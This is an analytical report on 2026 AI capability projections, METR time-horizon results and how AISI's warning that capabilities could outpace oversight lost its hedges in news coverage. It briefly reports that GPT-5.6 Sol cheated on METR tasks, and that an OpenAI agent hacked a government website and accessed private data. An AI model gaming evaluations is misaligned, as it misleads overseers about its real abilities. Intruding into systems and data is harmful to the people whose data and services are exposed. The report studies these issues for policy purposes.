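In early 2026, the length of tasks AI agents could complete grew faster than the International AI Safety Report had assumed, and by the summer METR's tests had become too easy to measure task length properly. METR and Epoch AI publish results for task length and benchmark scores, but outsiders can check the projections of training compute only against rough estimates.

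The most useful result on task length is METR's May 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which put the model's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%. The table compares this and other results with the projections from earlier sections.

| Projection | Condition | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: software tasks of several hours, 80% success | the seven-month doubling continues | 2027 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
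| Bengio and colleagues: software tasks of several days, 80% success in one passage and no rate in another | the trend, or the "current rate", continues | 2030 | 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%; two working days or more at 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 55%, then 75%, on undergraduate-level FrontierMath | none; a forecast with a 50% chance | 2027 and 2030 | 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
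| OECD, progress stalls: 52 minutes, 80% success | one more doubling, then none | mid-2030 | passed by May 2026 |
| OECD, progress slows: 12 hours, 80% success | each doubling takes 30% longer | mid-2030 | 3 hours 6 minutes, with four years to go |
| UN panel: days or weeks of a programmer's work, no success rate | doubling every four to seven months continues | "soon" | two working days or more at 50%; weeks are too long to measure |
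| Kendall: weeks of software engineers' work | "extrapolate this trend" | end of 2027 | not yet due |

### Early results and unmet conditions

The safety report's first projection came true before 2027 began, since three hours is arguably "several". If horizons had doubled every seven months from half an hour in December 2025, they would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in June 2027. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which reached that horizon, 14 months earlier, in April 2026. Part of the gap arose because METR changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If 80% horizons rose by as much, the trend should start from about 46 minutes, and Mythos was ten months early.

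By the definitions used here, the projection was neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met. Task length grew faster than the assumed doubling every seven months. A planner who expected task lengths of "several hours" in mid-2027 still had about a year less to prepare.

The trend fitted to the 80% horizon turned out to be too cautious, though there was reason to expect it to be too optimistic. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The 80% horizon had climbed to half an hour through that range, so a trend fitted there should have overestimated progress on the harder tasks beyond it.

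The OECD's scenarios fared worse on task length. The stalled scenario had a 50% horizon of 4.6 hours in 2030, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it with 12 hours in the month the OECD's staff published. Even the accelerating scenario had an 80% horizon of 58 minutes for April 2026, or about an hour and a half after the same allowance for METR's new tasks. Mythos reached at least twice that. One exceptional model doesn't establish a trend, and the OECD's staff never claimed that any of the four scenarios was likely. But they meant the scenarios to span the plausible range, and two months after publication the best measurement was outside it.

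The stalled scenario's description has so far been more accurate than its number. In that scenario, AI in 2030 still has trouble with reliability and needs people to write detailed prompts, supply context and check the results. Much of the evidence from real work in late 2026 fits this description.

On FrontierMath, the forecasters expected a gradual rise. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, up from about 5% for the best model in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also gave Astra a record score for mathematics. The forecasts were for undergraduate-level problems, so the Tier 4 score doesn't test them directly. But a model that solves nearly all the research-level problems has almost certainly passed 55% on the easier ones, and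 probably 75% too, more than three years early.

In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so the forecasters had been predicting scores on a faulty test. One early result also does not refute a forecast that gave even odds. Judging the forecasters fairly would require knowing how much probability they put on scores above 90% by 2026, but the safety report gives only the medians.

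The UN panel projected that AI agents would soon handle tasks of two working days, or 16 hours. Agents had arguably reached that point before the panel published, since METR had reported a 16-hour time horizon for Mythos at 50% success nearly two months earlier. At 80% success, agents were still well short of a single working day. The success rate also affects how quickly agents would have to improve to meet Kendall's projection. Starting from Mythos, their time horizon at 50% success would reach 80 hours by December 2027 if it doubled every eight or nine months. At 80% success, it would have to double about every four months.

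The UK ministers who told Parliament that growth would continue were right, but they gave no rate, so they would have been wrong only if growth had stopped.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

When a model passes almost every task, METR has little data for fitting a curve, so little evidence separates the best models. As a simplified example, suppose all 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's suite took 12 hours, and a model's success rate fell with task length along METR's usual curve. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete about 17 of the 31, and one with a horizon of 32 hours about 22. Chance alone could produce that difference of about five tasks, even though the second model's horizon is twice as long.

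This problem was visible before Mythos. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But Timothy Lee pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability, and that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR stressed at the time that its staff meant it when they called the measurement extremely noisy.

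Then, in June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Depending on how METR scored those attempts, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest figure puts Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The highest is well over a working month, which Kwa and colleagues' trend line did not reach until 2029. It is about 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or more than two and a half years of progress on the seven-month trend. The two higher figures are themselves extrapolations, because they are far above the 16 hours that METR considers its measurement limit.

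Even a well-made forecast is hard to score in these conditions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that in January a METR researcher predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40. The forecast specifies a measure, a date and probabilities, which most official projections lack. The result for Mythos rules out roughly the lowest fifth of the forecast distribution, but METR's suite could not distinguish a true value near 24 hours from one near 71.

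METR responded by making its tests harder, and Kinniment and colleagues published the new results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, they added open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks reduce saturation, but they also make METR rely more on estimated lengths, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. The summary gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the original figure was seven.

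AISI's cyber suite had already run short of hard tasks in April. AISI has since estimated a different kind of horizon for GPT-6 Astra, 30 minutes on mathematics problems that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar test on a broader set of tasks and puts the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had projected that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, Astra had passed the first figure and perhaps the second, and it was close to saturating the broader suite too.

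### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

The main evidence for a new acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, an estimate that included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and METR attributed the difference to the newer models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Most government bodies are in that position for most models.

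METR is less sure of its wider conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Readers cannot weigh most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the parts METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wants far more concrete evidence.

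Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but spending also buys staff and experiments, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

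Progress looks steadier among public models. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's capability index in August 2025, and Jaeho Lee gives 166 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 15 points a year, the same as the average since April 2024.

Steady growth on this index can still mean that time horizons are doubling faster than every seven months. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, while the pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year, means one about every seven. The rule rests on a small sample of models, but it suggests why the safety report's projection missed. The pace may have increased in 2024, nearly two years before Bengio's team published, and a doubling time averaged over six years would not have shown it.

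Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this. It finds that progress clearly accelerated on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The steady trend may not last either. By November the record on Epoch's index was 174, which was 8 points above Astra's score and about half a year's growth in less than three months. The rise could be another jump like the one with Mythos, or the first public sign of the faster pace that METR saw inside Anthropic.

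### Shorter tasks at work

Naam, a technology writer, makes the most detailed case that the benchmarks mislead. In September OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often its AI agents succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths, and Naam read the trend as flat. Google then released a similar chart for one period, and OpenAI updated its own in November. From these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch's index are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

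Some of that gap arises because METR's testers were new to the code, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full tenfold difference leaves a gap of three or four times, which is about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. By itself, the gap mostly changes when AI reaches a given level.

His claim about the rate of growth matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the gap between tests and work is widening, and no fixed correction will convert test results into results at work. But the period covers about one doubling on the four-month trend, and the evidence comes from one company, since Google's chart doesn't track change over time. Staff may also hand over vaguer and harder jobs as models improve, which would hold down the success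 rate even while ability rose.

Two other tests gave results consistent with Naam's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who was in the writing group for the February safety report, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

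### Which caveats helped

Most of the possible breaks in the trend that officials named, from the interim report of 2024 to the UN panel's report two months after METR's result for Mythos, would have slowed progress. Shortages of chips, data or energy could still slow it. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that. A reader who had planned for the trend, with delay as the only risk, would have been unprepared when progress first ran faster than the trend.

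Bengio and colleagues did better in February by saying that progress could also accelerate if AI began to help with AI research. METR now estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Forecasters in the February report's pilot study gave the pace an 8% to 20% chance of tripling. METR estimates that the pace has doubled at one company, Anthropic, with a tripling at the edge of what it considers possible.

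None of the official lists covered the possibility that the trend had already changed. If the reasoning models of 2024 cut the doubling time from seven months to four, a writer in 2026 could have warned readers by giving the doubling time for the latest two years beside the one for all six. METR had already published both figures and warned that the recent one was based on few models.

Saturated tests make it hard to check whether the safety report's condition, "if this trend continues," has been met. METR could still check in May using the horizon at 80% success, but after the summer nobody could say whether the horizon at 50% success was growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate. Saturation can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier cannot rise much above 97.6%, so they will level off even if the models keep improving. An official who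 sees a chart of those scores without an explanation may mistake the leveling off for the plateau that the bottlenecks were expected to cause.

The caveat about scope has held up best. In the box projecting multi-day tasks by 2030, Bengio and colleagues limited the claim to "well-scoped software engineering tasks" and said it was unclear how far progress would carry over to fields where performance is hard to assess. Several retellings mentioned software but left out "well-scoped". By November 2026 "well-scoped" mattered more than the limit to software, because much of the shortfall that Naam, Hong and METR found was in research work, where it is often unclear what a good result would look like.

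## "On the current course": AISI's letter and the Prime Minister, October to December 2026

In autumn 2026 two senior UK ministers discussed where AI was heading without using a doubling time. In October the AI minister spoke of an age of superintelligence. In November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from AISI's directors, including their admission that they were highly uncertain.

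### The AI minister's two phrases

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan gave his first speech since the government raised his post to Cabinet level. He argued that today's choices matter "as we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. Here he describes the crossing as already under way rather than forecasting it. The statement has no condition or date, and LBC mentions no assessment behind it.

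AISI's published work does not support the phrase either. In December 2025 the institute said only that AGI, a lower bar, was plausible in the coming years. AISI had also lost access to some of the newest models for a time. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from using them, and that Narayan announced in the same speech that AISI had resumed testing. He may have meant only that AI had become very capable. Meta used "superintelligence" just as loosely in its written evidence to MPs that week.

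Narayan also said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK's own cyber defences would be breached. The phrase can mean "likely, perhaps even inevitable" or "likely, though not inevitable", and most listeners will have heard the first. The only reason LBC reports for the claim is an incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website and accessed private data. That incident shows that such a breach can happen, but it is little evidence of how likely one is in the UK.

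The closest official assessment comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, according to Reuters (2026). This planning advice gives a period and a target but no probability. Narayan gave neither a period nor a target, and over enough years somebody will almost certainly breach some government system, with or without AI.

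In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that officials had taken services offline as a precaution and that there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen. Narayan never said what he meant by a breach, so the attack could count either as the breach he expected or as an attack that the defences largely withstood.

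### What AISI's directors wrote

Burnham's source was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a four-page letter dated 29 November from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence of this accelerating. They said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that "on the current course" the capabilities of AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

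Inc. Russia (2026) gives the fullest account of their evidence, much of which came from the companies:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the company's research work, but Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
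- At OpenAI, the average researcher managed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, the agents' work at OpenAI would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, at the prices OpenAI charges customers and leaving out the researchers' shares in the company.

Nobody could sensibly extend the Anthropic figure as officials had extended task length, because it is a share and cannot exceed 100%. It rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, doubling every five or six weeks or faster. At that pace it would have reached 100% by mid-November, before the directors wrote their letter. The OpenAI figure has no such limit, but it counts all the hours agents worked, whether or not the work was useful. The cost comparison depends on OpenAI's price list.

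All three figures measure how much work companies hand to AI. The directors' conclusion requires two further steps, and each adds uncertainty.

The first step is that handing over more work makes models improve faster. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic supports this, though with a wide margin of error. A test by Epoch AI is evidence against it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers only one technique, and AI could still speed up research substantially by doing the routine work. But the result suggests that AI can lead a quarter of Anthropic's tasks and still be far from replacing its researchers.

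The second step is that oversight falls behind, which could happen even if AI progress did not speed up. Inc. Russia reports that the directors worried about partial automation too. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and the errors those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so officials learn late what the models can do.

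The letter is therefore more than a conditional projection. "On the current course" is a condition, but "we believe" expresses the directors' judgement about what would follow. They immediately qualify it, but only loosely, since someone who is "highly uncertain" might put the chance at 10% or at 60%. A term from the intelligence analysts' probability scale, such as the "almost certain" that Baroness Lloyd used in January, would have been more informative.

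They were more open about their other caveats. According to Inc. Russia, they admitted that they did not know when or by how much progress would accelerate, and that many of their figures were the developers' own estimates. They said progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. The April letter from Kendall and Jarvis included none of these caveats.

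### What Burnham read out and what his office published

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the Commons' specialist committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* quotes him reading out the directors' conclusion along with its hedge. He also read out their statement that it was "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

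Then he added, in his own words, that "we're at the tipping point", where AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". A tipping point suggests a threshold beyond which change is hard to reverse, and the passages he had read out describe no such threshold.

The Prime Minister's Office's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), defines the tipping point differently, as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. It also says the world is approaching that point, whereas Burnham had told MPs that "we're at" his. The release, which the government put online ten minutes before the letter, does not include the words "highly uncertain". The letter left open whether AI could build better AI by itself, but the release says AI "advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control", which treats the direction as settled and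 only the arrival as uncertain. Anthropic, which supplied some of the letter's evidence, had been more cautious in *When AI builds itself*: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable."

The release also calls recent progress "much faster than anyone expected". It was faster than most official projections, but Kwa and colleagues had already considered a much faster trend in March 2025.

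Burnham gave MPs one new figure that could be read as a trend. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which is more than six times the monthly average for that period. He was right not to extrapolate from it, because it counts reports, and organisations are more likely to report an attack as AI-assisted when AI is being widely discussed.

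The Prime Minister's principles for a G20 agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", contain no projection of AI progress and are sensible at any pace. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The first would be hard to meet, since AISI's directors had written that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

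Britain will host the G20 leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate still held, the length would grow almost sixfold before the summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

### Where the hedge stood in the news

None of the headlines included the hedge, though most used "could". That is reasonable, because "could" presents the claim as a possibility, and a headline has little room to say how confident the directors were in their own judgement. The articles themselves varied more.

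CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) gives Burnham's quotation in full in the third paragraph. The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, has it in the fourth, below three bullet points, labelled "AI generated", that leave out the hedge. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also puts the hedge in the third paragraph, but reports that AISI "believes, though is not certain". That wording would also fit someone who is 90% sure, so it makes the directors sound much more confident than they were.

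Reuters and the Associated Press also disagree about who said that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributes the words to the letter, and the Associated Press to Burnham. The attribution matters because the claim is unhedged and readers will probably trust it more if it comes from AISI.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) keeps the phrase "highly uncertain" but applies it to the pace of progress. The warning that capabilities could outrun control follows in a separate sentence, qualified only by "could". In the letter, the directors' uncertainty applied to the warning itself.

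Other reports left out the hedge entirely. Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* begins its quotation just after the hedge, at "on the current course", and says that, according to forecasts by Burnham's advisers, AI is close to slipping out of human control. The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 shortened the directors' sentence and quoted it as Burnham's own words. Its story has the same headline as CNA's, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

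ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* rewrote the condition as "if current trends continue" and made recursive self-improvement the reason capabilities might outpace oversight. It also presented AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks as the research behind Burnham's comments. Those figures track the length of tasks AI can complete, not how much research AI does or how well people can supervise it. Readers will probably assume the sentence about control is based on the doubling times.

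| Version | Hedge | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, as Burnham read it | "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" | "on the current course" |
| Prime Minister's Office | none | none |
| LBC | in full, ninth paragraph | in full; "without new rules" in the headline |
| CNA | in full, third paragraph | in full |
| The Straits Times | in full, fourth paragraph; missing from the bullet points | in full; missing from the bullet points |
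| Associated Press | "though is not certain", third paragraph | in full |
| IBTimes UK | moved to the pace of progress | "on the current trajectory" |
| Polish Express | none | in full |
| ITPro | none | "if current trends continue" |
| bdnews24 | none | none |

LBC's headline replaced the condition with "without new rules". That fits what Burnham was asking for, but new rules are only one of the ways AI could leave its current course.

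### Leaving the course

Anyone with new measurements can check a claim that begins "if this trend continues", because it refers to a single line on a chart. "On the current course" covers at least two things, how fast capabilities grow and how fast oversight improves, and the conclusion depends on the gap between them. The course would change if shortages of computing power or data slowed progress, if companies chose to slow down, or if people became much better at monitoring AI systems. The directors presumably hoped that the government would help with the last of these, and if it succeeds, nobody will be able to tell whether their warning was right.

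AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models and for openness about automated research. Inc. Russia reports that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own limits. Burnham's four principles also concern oversight and the uses of AI, and none would limit how fast capabilities grow.

In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would include measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Six weeks is about a third of a doubling at AISI's February rate. Even if the delay carried through in full, it would leave cyber task lengths about a fifth shorter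 on any given date, and growth would then resume at the same pace. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. A pause changes the course only if it lasts or the company resumes with better safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits that could make the condition measurable. InfoCom reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and wanted companies to have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Officials could then at least see when a model was approaching a limit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, the source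 of much recent progress. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

In a blog post also dated 1 December, two days after the directors had called themselves highly uncertain, AISI's staff said they saw no evidence of a coming slowdown in cyber capabilities. The two statements are compatible because the staff were describing one kind of capability, which AISI measures, while the directors were comparing AI capabilities in general with people's ability to control them.

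## Why caveats are lost, and the argument over how to word projections

Projections of AI progress have lost caveats at every step from executive summary to headline. Researchers have measured similar losses in health news, in AI-written summaries and in how people read words such as "likely". None of the experiments below used a projection of AI progress, so their results apply only partly to government documents.

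### From press release to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the underlying research papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than anything in the paper. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale, with separate levels for saying that wine "might increase", "can increase" and "increases" cancer risk. Officials strengthen claims in a similar way when they change "could" to "will".

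| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, when the release did | News stories that contained it, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists seem mostly to have repeated claims as strongly as the press releases stated them. Press officers gained little coverage by exaggerating. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and chance could explain the difference. The study is observational, so something in the papers themselves may have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

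*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) then looked at caveats, adding 534 press releases from journals such as the Lancet and Nature to the team's earlier sample. Only about 15% of the combined releases contained a caveat. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were more than nine times higher when the press release did, and the researchers found no evidence that caveats reduced coverage.

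Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested cause and effect in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine UK press offices. They took 312 unpublished press releases and suggested changes to some of them, chosen at random. Some suggestions matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, using words such as "may" for correlations. Others added a separate statement about what the study could show. The press offices accepted about 60% of the suggested statements, and many releases already had suitable wording, so the groups ended up more alike than planned.

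The researchers randomly chose which press releases would get a statement about cause and effect. Such a statement appeared in 15% of news stories when they had intended to add one to the release and 10% when they had not, a gap that could be due to chance. Grouping the releases by whether they actually contained the statement gives 20% and zero, but those groups were no longer random. Coverage did not fall in either comparison.

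Even on the more favourable comparison, four in five stories dropped the separate statement. The strength of the main claim carried over better. When the release's main claim matched the evidence, 67% of news stories' main claims did too, against 39% when it didn't. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a bold claim about a proper experiment also counted as a match, and journalists tend to make bold claims anyway. But they suggest that news stories are more likely to keep a qualification if it is part of the main claim than if it has its own sentence.

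The retellings of AISI's Trends Report fit this research well. DIGIT copied the government's press release almost word for word, including its mistake about experts, and the outlets that wrote of "performance" doubling in "some areas" were repeating AISI's own summary. But scientists usually approve a university's press release, which is why Sumner and colleagues held them mostly responsible for the exaggeration in 2014, whereas AISI's staff may never have seen the ministers' April letter before it went out. The studies also do not cover speeches or answers in Parliament, where some of the largest losses of caveats occurred. The finding on coverage probably applies even more strongly to ministers, since newspapers report a warning about AI attacks because ministers signed it, and would still have reported it if it had included the word "cyber".

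Press offices can also become more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases overstating correlational results fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study appeared. It notes that other factors or natural fluctuation could explain the fall.

### What AI models drop

Officials and journalists increasingly have software to summarise texts for them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models, the newest from early 2025. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if the summary replaced a quantified result with a general one, the past tense with the present, or a finding with a recommendation.

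The summaries had twice the odds of containing such a conclusion as the original abstracts. On medical abstracts, three of the newer models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased overgeneralisation overall. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%.

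The change from past to present tense matters most for projections, because "doubles every seven months" has no end date, unlike "doubled". But Peters and Chin-Yee counted every such change as an overgeneralisation, even where the evidence might justify it, and they did not check whether summaries lost conditions, success thresholds or margins of error. The models they tested are also several generations old. Models could still lose a caveat in November 2026, when the AI-generated bullet points above the Straits Times' report on Andy Burnham left out the hedge in AISI's letter. One case can't show how often this happens.

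Brevity alone doesn't explain the losses. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors, and these were not significantly broader than the original articles. The AI summaries of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion. Experts writing for readers who might act on the text can evidently keep the scope in a short summary. The team behind the February 2026 safety report also had the expertise, but its summary box left out the success threshold.

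### How people read "likely", "could" and "will"

Even when a caveat is kept, readers may not understand it as its author intended. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants stated the range of probabilities they thought the reports' authors meant, and the researchers measured how much it overlapped with the official range.

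| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% |
| The word, with a link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| The word, with a pop-up definition | 40% |
| The word, with the range in brackets after it | 66% |

Only about half the people given a link or a pop-up with definitions of probability words used it even once. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which people clicked through to the definitions one time in eight. Professionals also disagree about what these words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, ten of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less.

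These results apply more directly to government documents than the health news results do, because the test sentences came from official reports. But the participants were mostly Australians with nothing at stake, and those who were better with numbers came somewhat closer to the official meaning, so an experienced analyst might do better. A minister's private secretary probably reads much as the participants did and won't look up a definition in an annex.

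The word "could" is a particular problem for AI projections. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that IPCC reports use "can" and "could" repeatedly, although the IPCC's scale assigns them no probability. When Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, asked people about a batch of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people tended to use "certain" for the low values and "possible" for the highest, which few batteries reached. Juanchich et al. report that people also use "will" for the bottom of a range. According to the full title of *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013), listeners nevertheless believe that extreme predictions of what "can" happen are probable.

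If people interpret "could" and "will" in AI projections as they use them when talking about batteries, "agents could complete tasks of several days by 2030" describes the top of the projected range, and "agents will" describes the bottom. Changing "could" to "will" would then present the highest projected outcome as the lowest. "Could" would also be a weaker caveat than it seems, since readers may take the top of the range for the probable result.

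Phrases that express the same probability can also push readers in opposite directions. In an experiment described by Teigen, people advised a patient who was considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Of those who saw only a number, 58% recommended it. The sentence from AISI's directors used both kinds of phrase. "Highly uncertain" draws attention to reasons AI might not outrun human control, and "could advance faster" to reasons it might. The editors who started the quotation after the hedge kept only the phrase that draws attention to the danger.

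### Two precedents

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute about RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions and a large expansion of coal. Researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual". Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, noted that this label suggests the scenario is the likely outcome if society makes no concerted effort to cut emissions. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, arguing that "more-realistic baselines make for better policy".

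Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, objected the same day. He pointed out that a Wall Street Journal opinion piece "highly dismissive of the need for rapid reduction in global carbon emissions" had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario, arguing that its emissions were within 1% of the historical total and that it best matched current and stated policies up to mid-century. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the label but found the change "just not very substantive".

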